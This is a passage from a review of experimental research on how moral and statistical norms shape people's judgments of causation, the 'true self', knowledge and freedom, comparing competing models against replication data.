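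Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, tested the formula's shape in more detail, using only probabilities. Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. In one experiment he wins a dollar only if the left box yields a green ball and the right box a blue one, and in the other either ball is enough. The chance of drawing each colour varied from 10% to 100% in steps of ten, which gave 100 combinations. About 1,000 people in each experiment rated whether drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. With p as the chance of drawing the ball, the formula's predictions correlated with the average ratings at .73 when Joe needed both balls and .64 when he needed only one. An older measure, based on how much the cause raised the probability of the outcome, did equally well in the first experiment but not in the second.

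These correlations are respectable for a formula with nothing adjusted to fit the data, but the errors follow a pattern. When Joe needed both balls, people's ratings of the green ball dropped sharply once he was certain to draw a green one. The chance of drawing a blue ball also stopped affecting their ratings at that point, although the formula implies that supersession should be strongest there. When either ball was enough, people rated the green ball slightly higher if the blue ball was rare. The formula reduces to pC in this case, so the blue ball should have no effect. Most of this last effect came from the cases in which the blue ball was certain, and Kominsky and colleagues had found no such effect.

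### A rival based on correlation

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, agree that people imagine alternatives but propose a different calculation. In their model, for simple cases like these, people judge C to be a cause to the extent that C and the outcome are correlated across the alternatives they imagine. Those alternatives stay close to what really happened because, for each factor, people either copy what happened or draw a new value according to how likely the factor was to occur. When Quillien and Lucas fitted the model to experimental data, it worked best with copying 73% of the time.

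Both models predict inflation when the outcome needs both factors and deflation when either is enough, so Quillien and Lucas designed a game in which their predictions differ. A player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. Two of the urns have a 10% chance of yielding a coloured ball, and the other two have a 90% chance. Suppose all four balls drawn are coloured. None of the draws was necessary, because any three would have been enough, so the necessity/sufficiency model gives the likely draws more credit. The correlation model gives more credit to the unlikely draws, because in most imagined rounds the player gets coloured balls from both 90% urns and needs one more from a 10% urn.

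People rated the unlikely draws higher, by 6.45 to 5.35 on a nine-point scale. The analysis included only 37 people, but a larger experiment shows that people were not just attracted to rare events. It used three urns, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of a coloured ball, and the player needed two coloured balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, people rated the 50% urn highest. The correlation model predicts this because players usually fail with the 5% urn and succeed with the 95% urn, so the result usually depends on the 50% urn. When the 95% urn produced a black ball and the other two draws succeeded, people rated the 5% urn highest.

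The correlation model can also explain why a rare blue ball made the green one seem more of a cause when Joe needed only one of them, but it does worse with Sam and Brook. When the outcome needs both C and A, the correlation between C and the outcome is the square root of pA(1 − pC) / (1 − pC × pA). With the invented values of 0.9 and 0.2, C's violation raises this from 0.69 to 0.94 when A obeys its norm and from 0.16 to 0.41 when A breaks it. Both increases are about 0.25, so there is practically no interaction. Gill and colleagues tried 1,944 combinations of values and found that the correlation model predicted a positive interaction in 47% of them, while the necessity/sufficiency model predicted one in all of them. Someone who prefers the correlation model could choose values from the 47%, but would need an independent reason to do so.

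Neither model is clearly better overall. The correlation model does better in games of chance, and the necessity/sufficiency model does better in stories about broken norms. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) compared such models in a more realistic situation, where causes only made their effects more likely and some causes acted through others. A new model called the Exogenous Sampler matched the leading ones and also specified the mental steps involved, but because it did not outperform them, the choice of formula remains open.

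### Why wrong and unusual share one number

In the necessity/sufficiency model, wrongness and rarity both lower the same p. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) had already left "normality" deliberately ambiguous between the two, conjecturing that they affect causal judgments in roughly the same way. Icard and colleagues' main argument for combining them is that inflation, supersession and deflation occur with both kinds of norm, and one explanation is simpler than two. They also cite evidence that people describing how an event could have gone differently tend to mention common possibilities and good ones.

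The sizes of the effects fit this less well. In Icard and colleagues' experiments, wrongdoing produced more than twice as much inflation as rarity (2.24 points versus 1.00) but only slightly more deflation (0.93 versus 0.78). If wrongdoing only lowered p further, we would expect both effects to grow. Blame could explain the difference, because it would raise a wrongdoer's rating in every case, adding to inflation and reducing deflation. But the moral and statistical experiments used different stories, so this comparison is only suggestive.

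Gill and colleagues also found no sign of the interaction in the data about Joe's boxes, where only probabilities vary, even in the combinations where the formula predicts it most strongly. The interaction may exist only for prescriptive norms, or people may treat a game with explicit percentages as a mathematical puzzle instead of judging causes as they normally would. A story that described rarity in words would avoid the percentages, but it might require a very large sample. Gill and colleagues estimate that even the moral interaction requires about 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, and rarity has much weaker effects in stories.

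Combining statistical and prescriptive norms also requires a rule for when they conflict. Icard and colleagues describe an experiment by Roxborough and Cumby in which administrative assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to but always did. When one of each took a pen, people still tended to say that the professor, not the assistant, caused the problem. The prescriptive norm evidently counted for more, but the model does not specify how much more. Until someone measures p separately from the causal ratings, researchers can choose whatever weighting fits their results.

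Rarity and wrongness also give us different reasons to single out a cause. The assistant's unusual visit helps to explain why the pens ran out on that day and not another, whereas we can tell from the rule whose behaviour ought to change. Someone who set p from frequencies alone would name the assistant as the cause. Others could agree with that person about every event and frequency but name the professor, and the formula describes how their values might lead them to that answer. However, an irrelevant rule, such as the one against skating in a grey shirt, could lower p just as a relevant one does.

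## Which feelings and acts belong to a person's true self

In most of the stories about causes, readers agreed about which act was wrong, so those experiments provide little evidence about what happens when people's values conflict. Judgments about a person's "true self" provide better evidence, because researchers have asked liberals and conservatives about the same people. The true self is the part of a person's psychology that others take to be who he or she really is.

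Knobe has discussed the real case of Mark Pierpont, a Christian who was attracted to men although his church had taught him that this was wrong. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes two opposite views of Pierpont's true self. On one view, his desires reveal it, since he has them even though he disapproves of them. According to Knobe, this view is more popular with the general public. Most philosophers have held instead that our deepest commitments and values define us, so Pierpont's religious convictions belong to his true self and his desires do not.

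Knobe thinks ordinary people don't consistently follow either view. The Dish's blog post *The True Self* (2011) quotes his explanation that they make "a judgment about what sorts of lives are really worth living". On his account, whether people find Pierpont's true self in his desires or his convictions depends on whether they think a gay life is valuable or wrong.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this idea in the last of three studies. In one story, a man feels a strong distaste for anyone who engages in homosexual behaviour but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. In the other, a man has a strong desire to sleep with other men but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. Each participant read one story and said whether the man's belief was part of his true self. Liberals tended to say yes about the belief that homosexuality is acceptable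 and no about the belief that it is wrong, while conservatives tended to do the reverse. Neither group consistently identified the true self with considered beliefs, which would have meant saying yes about both men, or with feelings, which would have meant saying no about both.

However, liberals and conservatives differ in their factual beliefs as well as their values. Someone who thinks people are born with their sexual orientation has a reason to see the desire as more central to the true self than the belief, whether or not he thinks acting on the desire is wrong.

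### Changes for the better and for the worse

Newman, Bloom and Knobe's other two studies were about people who change. In Study 1, 130 participants read about twelve people whose behavior had changed, four for the better, four for the worse and four in a morally neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. The direction of the moral changes varied between participants. For example, some read about a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, while others read about the reverse change.

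Participants then chose what had caused the new behaviour. The options were the man's true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self (the things he had learned from society or other people) or neither. They also rated how far he was now being true to the deepest aspects of his being.

In Study 2, 201 people who identified as liberal or conservative read about eight political or moral changes. Four were conservative, such as from atheist to religious or from promiscuous to monogamous, and four were liberal, such as from sexist to egalitarian or from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated whether something deep within the person had always been calling him to make the change.

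Lee and Feldman's *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans from an online labour platform. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, confirms that they collected no data until the journal platform had accepted their plan. The table compares the effect sizes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each figure is roughly the share of the variation in answers that the effect accounts for, excluding variation due to the other factors in the analysis.

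| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: good, bad or neutral change, on the choice of true self | .39 (.25 to .51) | .20 (.16 to .23) |
| Study 1: good, bad or neutral change, on the rating | .33 (.19 to .45) | .22 (.15 to .25) |
| Study 2: match between the participant's politics and the change | .04 (.00 to .11) | .35 (.29 to .41) |

Study 1 replicated, though with smaller effects. Participants chose the true self as the cause of 68% of the good changes, 54% of the bad ones and 37% of the neutral ones. People don't think the true self is entirely good, since they traced more than half of the bad changes to it. The ratings had a different order, averaging 6.81 out of 9 for good changes, 5.74 for neutral ones and 5.23 for bad ones. This suggests that people see someone who has become worse as less true to himself than someone who has made a neutral change, such as buying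 a different computer.

A flaw in the choice between the true and surface selves may explain part of this discrepancy. It defines the surface self as what someone has learned from others, which mixes how deep a trait is with where it came from. In the story about a boss, people chose the true self more often when he had become worse (59%) than when he had become better (44%), perhaps because they thought a boss learns to treat people well from those around him. On the rating scale, which did not mention learning, they still rated the improved boss as being truer to himself.

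### The observer's own values

In Study 2, which matters more for the question of values, the replication found a much larger effect than the original had. On the nine-point scale, liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 on average and the conservative ones 4.89, while conservatives rated the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative ones 6.63. The effect grew steadily with the strength of people's political views.

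| Participant's political position | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely conservative | 5.54 | 7.03 |
| Very conservative | 5.57 | 6.81 |
| Somewhat conservative | 5.58 | 6.09 |
| Centre | 5.81 | 5.65 |
| Somewhat liberal | 6.02 | 5.30 |
| Very liberal | 6.05 | 4.89 |
| Extremely liberal | 6.22 | 4.34 |

The ratings for conservative changes differ by 2.7 points between the two extremes, and those for liberal changes by only 0.7. This is probably because most conservatives would also welcome two of the "liberal" changes, from greedy to generous and from vandalising abortion clinics to leaving them alone. If so, people disagreed about the true self mainly where they disagreed about values, as Newman, Bloom and Knobe's account predicts. The ratings probably also depend on some factual beliefs. One of the conservative changes was from homosexuality to heterosexuality,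 and people who doubt that anyone's orientation can change have a non-moral reason to think such a change was superficial.

The confidence intervals for the two versions of Study 2 are far apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. American politics may have become more divisive between the original study and 2022, when Lee and Feldman collected their data. They also let people call themselves independent, which left fewer reluctant partisans in the two groups. Asking whether each change was pro-liberal or pro-conservative may also have drawn attention to politics. A reviewer worried that people who stated their own politics first would answer to match, but according to the article, participants stated their politics only at the end.

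Lee and Feldman also asked how well each change fit social norms. Most correlations between these answers and the true-self judgments were between .07 and .21 in Study 1 and between .10 and .30 in Study 2, and a few in Study 1 were practically zero. A correlation of .20 means that one answer accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. In the story about the racial identification law, judgments of intention seemed to follow the norm in force, whatever readers thought of it, but judgments of the true self seem to follow people's own values much more closely than what they think society expects. This last comparison is rough, because a correlation can be large only if people differ in what they think the norms are, and they may have largely agreed about the obvious cases in Study 1.

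### Happiness, weakness of will and blame

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argued that belief in a good true self also explains why people's values affect four other judgments. For each judgment, they repeated an earlier experiment and added a question about the true self.

One of the four is about happiness. In one version of a story, Maria is busy with her children, who adore her, and still makes time for her old friends. In the other, she is trying to live like a celebrity in Los Angeles and is no longer honest or nice to old friends unless they know someone famous. In both, she feels good almost every day, is rarely sad or lonely and is highly satisfied with her life. Psychologists generally define happiness by these three features, so by their definition she is happy both times.

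Across this pair of stories and three similar ones, 161 people rated the statement that the character was happy at 6.25 out of 7 when the character lived a good life and 5.21 when the life was bad. They were also more inclined to say that the bad characters felt very differently about their lives "deep down" (5.35, compared with 3.93 for the good characters). In a mediation analysis, people's moral judgments predicted their beliefs about the true self, which predicted their judgments of happiness. This fits the theory, but readers may also have doubted the stories' descriptions of how the characters felt. One of the other characters is a nurse who poisons patients, and readers could reasonably suspect that someone who does this and reports feeling wonderful is hiding something.

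People's judgments of what someone values follow a similar pattern. In one experiment, 54 students considered two versions of a story about a man named Jim. In one, he believes in racial equality but sometimes feels and acts on a pull towards racial discrimination. In the other, he believes in discrimination but feels and acts on a pull towards equality. In both, he wishes he could get rid of the feeling. Many philosophers hold that people value only what they approve of on reflection, which would mean that Jim never values what he feels drawn to. But the students agreed more that he valued equality than that he valued discrimination, and more that his true self drew him towards equality. Their ratings of his beliefs and feelings hardly differed between the versions, so they had apparently understood the facts about his mind in the same way.

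Newman, De Freitas and Knobe also tested judgments about weakness of will, using a story about a robber and one, originally Sousa and Mauro's, about a professional assassin named John. In one version of John's story, he decides that it would be best to quit, but the next day, still sure of this, he gives in to the money and kills someone. In the other, he decides to carry on killing but gives in to the feeling that it is wrong and looks for a peaceful job. He acts against his own decision both times, which is what philosophers usually mean by weakness of will. The 139 participants rated John's weakness of will at 5.73 out of 9 when he gave in to doing wrong and 2.74 when he gave in to doing right.

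Newman, De Freitas and Knobe suggest that people call an act weak-willed if it goes against the agent's true self, but this can explain only a small part of the result. Participants tended to reject the claim that John had gone against his true self in both versions, rating it 3.42 in the bad version and 2.67 in the good one. That difference is 0.75 points, compared with 2.99 for weakness of will. Even if each extra point on the true-self question added a whole point on the weakness question, the true self would account for only a quarter of the gap. It seems more likely that "weakness" sounds like a criticism, and that people are reluctant to criticise someone for giving up murder.

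The fourth judgment is about blame and praise. Pizarro and colleagues had found in 2003 that people give less blame for a bad act done in uncontrollable anger than for the same act done calmly, but don't give less praise for a good act done in uncontrollable sympathy. The theory's explanation is that people see the sympathy as part of the true self and the anger as outside it. When 327 people read such stories, acting on impulse reduced blame from 7.93 to 7.24 on a nine-point scale and praise from 6.96 to 6.66. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = .08), so the experiment is not firm evidence that the asymmetry exists, let alone that the theory explains it.

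Mediation analyses cannot establish what causes what, so the last experiment directly varied what participants were told about a man's true self. The 570 participants read that he was either fundamentally good or fundamentally evil "deep down in his very essence", and then read one of the stories from the earlier experiments. They were more willing to say that the evil man was happy while living a bad life (a difference of 0.53 standard deviations) and blamed him more for bad acts done on impulse (0.35). The differences for what he valued (0.10) and for weakness of will (0.16) were in the predicted direction but so small that, with about 140 people answering each question, they could easily be due to chance.

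The result for happiness is hard to explain on the pragmatic account. If people withheld the word "happy" to avoid approving of a bad life, they should have been at least as reluctant to use it for the evil man. But they also read that he had no compassion for others and never felt remorse. A man without remorse would probably enjoy a cruel life more, so they may have drawn an ordinary conclusion about his feelings.

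Newman, De Freitas and Knobe are cautious about extending their explanation to intentional action. On Sripada's account, readers think the chairman's deeper values are opposed to protecting the environment, but the theory of a good true self implies that even he is good underneath. Newman and colleagues suggest that people could hold both views, because someone's general attitudes need not be part of his true self.

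### People who expect the worst of others

Perhaps people connect good acts with the true self only because they think good acts are more typical. Most people behave decently most of the time, so it would be sensible to treat cruelty as an exception and look for an outside cause. If this is the explanation, people with a low opinion of humanity should give different answers.

De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested this in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* with 280 Americans, who read six of the stories about moral change from Study 1. Some rated how likely the person was to return to his old behaviour, and others rated how far he was now being true to his deepest self. All completed a questionnaire on misanthropy, with statements such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people". More misanthropic participants were more likely to expect a reformed person to return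 to his bad ways, but misanthropy had no detectable effect on judgments about the true self. Even the 39 most misanthropic people who answered that question gave higher ratings to people who had improved (5.92 out of 9) than to people who had become worse (4.10).

De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test using the assassin and the robber, without mentioning the true self, and again participants' misanthropy affected only what they expected the character to do. This is good evidence against the idea that people simply equate the true self with typical behaviour, since misanthropes expected relapse but still thought that reform was truer to the person. However, the questionnaire mainly measures distrust, and someone may lock his doors and count his change while believing that most people are decent. The sample may therefore have included few true misanthropes.

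De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the belief is peculiar to Americans, who tend to see a person as independent of others and to take a flattering view of themselves. They repeated Study 1 in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia, and analyzed responses from 551 people after excluding those who failed an attention check. Participants first completed twenty sentences beginning "I am", which confirmed that people in the other three countries described themselves more in terms of their relationships with others than Americans did. In all four countries, participants connected good changes with the true self more than bad ones, and the size of this gap did not differ significantly between countries.

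Whether a change was good or bad affected answers in much the same way in all four countries, but the countries differed clearly in how often people referred to the true self at all. Americans chose it as the cause of 63% of the good changes, compared with 54% in Russia, 44% in Singapore and 42% in Colombia. People in Singapore and Colombia gave some other explanation more often than not, even for a change they presumably approved of.

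Most of the participants outside the United States were university students, and the exclusions removed 40% of those in Singapore, so the samples do not represent whole countries well. De Freitas and colleagues want the theory tested in more countries and in small-scale societies, such as those of hunter-gatherers. Still, the gap is strikingly consistent, given that they chose countries with different religions, economies and conceptions of the self.

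### Becoming a different person

In 2014, Strohminger and Nichols asked people to imagine changes in another person's traits. People thought he would become most different if his moral traits changed, such as his empathy or his criminality. Changes in memory, perception and preferences mattered less. Lee and Feldman mention that a later replication succeeded. Philosophers since John Locke, by contrast, have often tied personal identity to memory, as Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) note.

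The direction of the moral change matters too. Heiphetz (2018) describes an experiment by Kevin Tobia in which people thought that fictional characters' identities changed more when the characters became worse than when they became better. Other researchers found the same pattern when only a belief changed. In *Do moral beliefs shape personalities in adults and adolescents*, published in Science Trends, they report that people saw more change in those who went from thinking hitting is wrong to thinking it is okay than in those who went the other way.

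A belief that the true self is good would explain this asymmetry. When Scrooge becomes generous at the end of *A Christmas Carol*, readers may feel that he has become himself, and so is in one sense still the same man. If a generous man became a miser, they would feel that he had lost an essential part of himself. People may also have a practical reason to care most about moral traits. De Freitas and colleagues cite evidence that these traits seem essential because they matter so much in dealing with others. We can still rely on a friend who forgets a holiday we took together, but we may have to end the friendship if he becomes cruel.

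But "a different person" is an idiom as well as a claim about identity. A woman who says that her husband is not the man she married means that he has changed, not that he is literally someone else. People in these studies may only have been saying how much someone had changed in ways they cared about, and a loss of kindness would be a large change of that kind even if nobody had a true self.

De Freitas and colleagues also report earlier research in which people gave similar answers about things that have no feelings. In one experiment, participants read about a nation with morally good laws in some regions and morally bad ones in others, and they tended to conclude that the good laws reflected the nation's true essence. People also associated good features with the essence of bands, universities and scientific papers. This tendency is therefore not just an optimistic view of human nature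 or an inference about somebody's hidden feelings.

One explanation is psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that things have an unobservable underlying essence. It appears early in childhood and in many cultures, which would help explain why the results for the true self are so stable. Essentialism does not by itself explain why people think the essence is good. De Freitas and colleagues speculate that people think of a thing's essence in terms of its purpose, and that its purpose is in some way to be good. But they point out that people often ascribe bad essences to groups they dislike, such as immigrants, while still thinking that an individual member is good deep down.

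### Whether there is a true self to be right about

Liberals and conservatives who disagree about Pierpont can both be wrong if people have no true selves. Philosophers such as Sartre and Foucault rejected the idea of a true self. A commentator quoted by the Dish argues more simply that the desires and the repression both come from Pierpont, so the "real" him is the man in conflict. A full description of his psychology would include what he wants, what he believes, how strongly he holds to each and how he came to do so. Calling one part of this "really him" does not seem to add any fact.

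A defender of the true self could define it as the traits that last longest, or as the ones a person endorses on reflection. Questions about the true self would then have factual answers, and observers with different values should agree on them if they knew enough about the person. But in Newman, Bloom and Knobe's third study, neither liberals nor conservatives applied the endorsement test consistently. Each group counted a considered belief as part of one man's true self but not the other's. If endorsement is the right definition, many people in both groups made mistakes, which would support the bias account.

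Alternatively, "true self" may be an openly evaluative phrase. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe compare it with "true love", "a true scientist" and "a true work of art". A woman may work in a laboratory all her life and still not be a true scientist if she cares only about promotion. Someone who says this accepts the facts of her career but is judging her against an ideal of science. If "true self" works in the same way, the effect of values on people's answers is no more surprising than it is for "cruel", and the competence account is correct almost by definition.

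The results for misanthropes support this reading. Misanthropes expected the reformed man to relapse but still thought his reform was true to his deepest self. If people thought of the true self as a hidden force that explains behaviour, they should use it to predict what someone will do next. The misanthropes' answers make more sense if they were saying which way of living was better for him than if they were describing what drives him.

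However, the researchers asked about more than a "true" self. In Study 1 they asked which part of a man's personality had caused his behaviour, and people answered as if the deepest part of him could be a cause. Participants also said that Maria felt differently about her life deep down, which is a claim about her feelings that could be false. An evaluation is harder to recognise when people express it as a claim about someone's feelings than when they use the word "cruel", and they may not recognise it themselves. If a man in Pierpont's position asks his friends who he really is, each may sincerely believe they are describing his character, and he may not realise that they are telling him how they think he ought to live.

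## Knowledge and freedom, and whether one explanation covers every case

There is usually a fact about what a person knew, even if there is none about who he really is. Courts and employers often ask what someone knew, and they expect the answer to depend on what he had seen, heard and worked out. Beebe and Buckwalter (2010), in *The epistemic side-effect effect*, tested whether it also depends on values. They kept Knobe's two stories about the chairman and asked whether he knew that the program would harm or help the environment. *Evaluative Effects on Knowledge Attributions*, a survey of this research, reports that several hundred undergraduates answered on a scale from −3 ("the chairman didn't know") to 3 ("the chairman knew"), with an average of 2.25 for the harm and 0.91 for the help. Almost twice as many people chose 3 for the harm as for the help.

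Both averages are on the "knew" side of the scale, so the difference is smaller than for intention, where most people say yes about one chairman and no about the other. Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect*, combined 98 comparisons between a bad version of a story and a good or neutral one, with 12,568 respondents in all. The pooled difference was 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.72). Calculated the same way, Knobe's original result for intention is about 1.5. Small studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.52, so the effect is probably real but much weaker than the one for intention.

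The size of the effect also varies a great deal between experiments. Maćkiewicz and colleagues estimated that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.34. If they follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between roughly zero and 1.3. Differences between the stories can't fully explain this variation, because the 16 comparisons that used the original environment story, sometimes in translation, varied just as much around a higher average of 0.85.

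Maćkiewicz and colleagues compared eight features across studies, and two clearly predicted the size of the effect. The effect was smaller when the norm in the story was not moral. It was also smaller when the question was about what a bystander knew instead of what the agent knew. Across 16 comparisons about bystanders, the average effect was 0.31. A bystander has done nothing wrong, so a wish to blame him can't explain why people more readily say that he knew about something bad. But blame could still contribute to the larger effect for agents.

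### Why "knew" is a harder case than "intentionally"

According to most theories of knowledge, whether someone knows something depends on whether their belief is true and how good their grounds for it are. The two chairmen are alike in both respects, since each hears one sentence from the same vice-president and the prediction comes true in both cases. Whether the result is welcome has no obvious bearing on how good the evidence for it was.

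The standard for "intentionally" may vary with the attitude people expect of the chairman, but it is hard to find a comparable standard for "knew". The best candidate is the amount of evidence that knowledge requires. Some philosophers think we need better evidence when more depends on being right. More seems to depend on it when the environment may be harmed, so people should then be less willing to say that the chairman knew, but they are more willing. Maćkiewicz and colleagues also cite cross-cultural research in which the stakes did not affect whether people ascribed knowledge.

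Accepting both answers as correct would also have odd consequences. Suppose an engineer has read a forecast that a new road will bring tourists to a quiet valley. A hotel owner and a hermit could agree about everything the engineer read and believed. But if values are part of knowledge, the hermit might be right that the engineer knew the tourists would come, and the hotel owner might be right that he didn't.

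If one group of readers is mistaken about the chairman, it could well be those who read the help version. It is strange that they hesitate to say he knew the program would help the environment, since the vice-president told him plainly that it would, and it did. Researchers who think the asymmetry is an error usually locate it in the harm version instead.

Both groups could be right if they inferred different facts about his mind. A chairman who doesn't care about the environment may hardly take in the news that his program will help it, but a warning of harm is harder to ignore. Readers might then reasonably think that the chairman who harmed the environment believed more firmly that the side effect would happen. Another non-moral suggestion, that people think bad outcomes are more likely, has less support. Maćkiewicz and colleagues found that the effect was not reliably smaller in studies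 where the side effect had a low chance of happening.

*Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) describes three experiments designed to reduce errors. Participants saw the harm and help versions together, took a test of reflective thinking, or read an explanation of the effects. The article presents the experiments as a challenge to the view that people make an error in the harm version. The experiments would rule out carelessness as an explanation, but people can reflect on a question and still get it wrong, especially if they can't check the answer independently.

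### What else the captain could have done

Moral judgments also affect whether people think someone acted freely. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015), in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, used a story about a captain whose ship will sink in a storm unless he makes it lighter. In one version he has to throw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other he has to throw his wife overboard. He does it and gets home safely. On a seven-point scale, 400 people rated the statement that the storm meant he was "forced to" do this at an average of 5.56 for the cargo and 2.54 for his wife.

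Whether the captain would have to throw his cargo or his wife overboard, he is physically able either to do it or to let the ship sink. But "forced" may express a value judgment, which would make it closer to "cruel" than to "caused". When a shopkeeper says that rising costs forced her to close, she means that staying open would have been worse, not that she couldn't. If so, people are right to say that the storm forced the captain to sacrifice his cargo but not his wife, and it is unsurprising that the answer depends on values.

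Phillips and colleagues proposed a single explanation for judgments of freedom, causation, intention and the distinction between doing something and allowing it to happen. They argued that all four judgments depend on which alternatives to what happened people regard as relevant. A dull presentation would not have taken place if the earth had lost its gravity, but nobody blames gravity for the presentation, because that possibility isn't worth considering. An alternative seems more relevant if it would replace something bad with something good. People therefore readily consider that the captain could have spared his wife, and they conclude that he was free to do so. They give less thought to whether he could have kept the cargo.

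The alternatives people consider differ between the four judgments. They consider other things the agent could have done when judging cause and freedom, and other attitudes he could have had when judging intention, much as in Pettit and Knobe's model. How alternatives affect the choice between "ended" and "allowed to end" is more controversial, and Phillips and colleagues rely only on the claim that they affect it in some way.

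To measure relevance, the researchers described a conversation in which Sam says that the captain could have decided not to throw his wife (or the cargo) overboard, and Alex objects that this isn't the relevant thing to consider. Participants rated how much they agreed with Alex. They found the alternative more relevant when the captain threw his wife overboard than when he threw the cargo (5.72 versus 3.43). They also found the alternative more relevant in the bad versions of the stories about the pens, Dr. Bennett and the chairman.

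In a mediation analysis, relevance appeared to account for a modest part of the moral effect in all four stories. The upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals were 36% of the effect for cause, 29% for force, 23% for ending or allowing and 12% for intention. The data also fitted the reverse order, in which people first decide whether the captain had a choice and then judge whether the alternative is relevant. Phillips and colleagues suggest that their measure of relevance may simply have been noisy.

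They therefore tried to change relevance directly. New participants read a morally neutral version of each story. In three of the experiments, one group summarised the events and the other wrote about what else the agent could have done. In the story about the chairman, the side effect was that the company's customers would become slightly older, and one group imagined that he had wanted this while the other imagined that he had wanted to avoid it. The table compares the results with those of the original moral change.

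| Judgment, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Neutral or good version | Bad version | Neutral story, comparison group | Neutral story, after imagining alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The captain had to do it | 5.56 | 2.54 | 6.17 | 5.46 |
| The professor caused the problem | 2.39 | 4.82 | 2.34 | 3.04 |
| Dr. Bennett ended the man's life | 3.01 | 4.54 | 2.90 | 3.46 |
| The chairman did it intentionally | 1.87 | 6.00 | 2.83 | 3.47 |

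All four judgments shifted in the same direction as they do when the act becomes morally worse, but only by about 15% to 37% as much. A short writing exercise may be a weak way to make an alternative seem relevant, so these percentages don't show how much of the moral effect relevance explains. Other influences could still account for much of it.

A final experiment separated considering an alternative from finding it relevant. In its story, Martin, a college football player, fails a chemistry course taught by a professor who repeats his old lectures and holds one review session. Some of the 250 participants imagined that the professor had improved his lectures and offered extra help. Others imagined that he had secretly added 30 points to each of Martin's marks. The second group were more likely to write that Martin would have passed in that case, but they agreed less that the professor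 had partly caused him to fail (1.50, compared with 2.36).

The result fits the theory, since people presumably see fraud as an alternative not worth considering. But imagining better lectures also draws attention to how little effort the professor made, while imagining fraud makes his actual conduct look honest. The exercise may therefore have changed participants' opinion of him, which may have changed their answers about cause.

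Sytsma (2023), in *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions*, raised the possibility that the writing exercise in the neutral stories, which asks what the professor could have done differently, may suggest that he ought to have done something differently. Sytsma used the same exercise to compare the two explanations for judgments of cause, and his results favoured the one in which the exercise works by changing people's moral evaluations. This weakens the most direct evidence for the relevant alternatives explanation. It casts less doubt on Phillips and Kominsky's similar experiment with levers, because few people would think worse of a lever after imagining that it had worked differently.

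### People who break a norm without knowing it

If one mechanism produces all these effects, something that weakens one of them should weaken the others. Kirfel and Phillips used this reasoning in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* to extend their test of 29 published effects. They used three versions of the ship story. In the first, the captain cuts loose cargo that contains his wife's art collection. In the second, there are also stowaways in the boxes, and he knows it. In the third, he doesn't know the stowaways are there.

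Kirfel and Phillips added a second run, with 1,328 people and wording closer to the original studies, and combined it with their first. After exclusions, this left 2,780 people, who each read three randomly chosen stories. Again 18 of the effects reappeared, with an average size of 1.25 standard deviations when the agent knowingly broke the norm and 0.44 when he didn't know.

The 11 failures included all three of Uttich and Lombrozo's stories about mere conventions, with differences of 0.24 or less. Even allowing for the reworded stories, this makes it doubtful that conventions affect judgments of intention as much as morals do. It also fits the smaller effect of non-moral norms on judgments of knowledge.

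In the second run, participants also rated how relevant it was to consider what the agent could have done differently. This rating rose by 1.12 standard deviations when the agent knowingly broke a norm, but by only 0.36 when the agent broke it unknowingly. Relevance was therefore lower when the agent was ignorant, as were the effects it is supposed to explain. Participants found it fairly relevant to consider what the ignorant agent could have known (0.80, compared with 0.39 for the agent who did know), but this difference was not statistically significant.

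Kirfel and Phillips conclude that the effects probably share a mechanism, because separate theories would each have to account for ignorance in their own way. This argument is weaker for intention, because nearly every theory of intention, even a completely value-free one, implies that a chairman who has no idea his program will harm the environment doesn't harm it intentionally. That result needs no special mechanism, and six of the 18 effects concerned mental states like intention and desire. The results for causation are stronger evidence for a shared mechanism, because whether the pens run out does not depend on whether Professor Smith has heard of the rule.

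The experiment also lacked a story in which the agent kept a norm without knowing it, so ignorance may lower some of these ratings even when nobody does anything wrong. Kirfel and Phillips left that story out because such an agent could seem reckless, and recklessness would itself break a norm.

Blame can explain the drop, since ignorance is an excuse. The result is harder to reconcile with Alicke's version of the bias account. People looking for reasons to condemn the agent should play down his ignorance, but the participants gave it a good deal of weight. Kirfel and Phillips also cite experiments in which a merely unusual act, which gives little reason for blame, seemed more of a cause only if the agent knew it was unusual.

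The simplest version of the relevant-alternatives theory has trouble as well. A captain who unknowingly drowns stowaways has still done something terrible, and sparing them would have improved the outcome just as much as if he had known they were there, so that alternative should seem just as relevant. To address this, Kominsky and Phillips had suggested that people judge how normal an act is by what the agent knew. Throwing a box of paintings overboard to save a ship is normal, and as far as the captain knew, that is all he did. People might instead consider only options that the agent could have recognised. Either explanation would fit the relevance ratings, but so would the view that "what could he have done differently?" is partly a question about fault. The ignorance results are therefore better evidence against theories in which breaking a norm matters by itself than they are for relevance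 over blame.

### One mechanism or several

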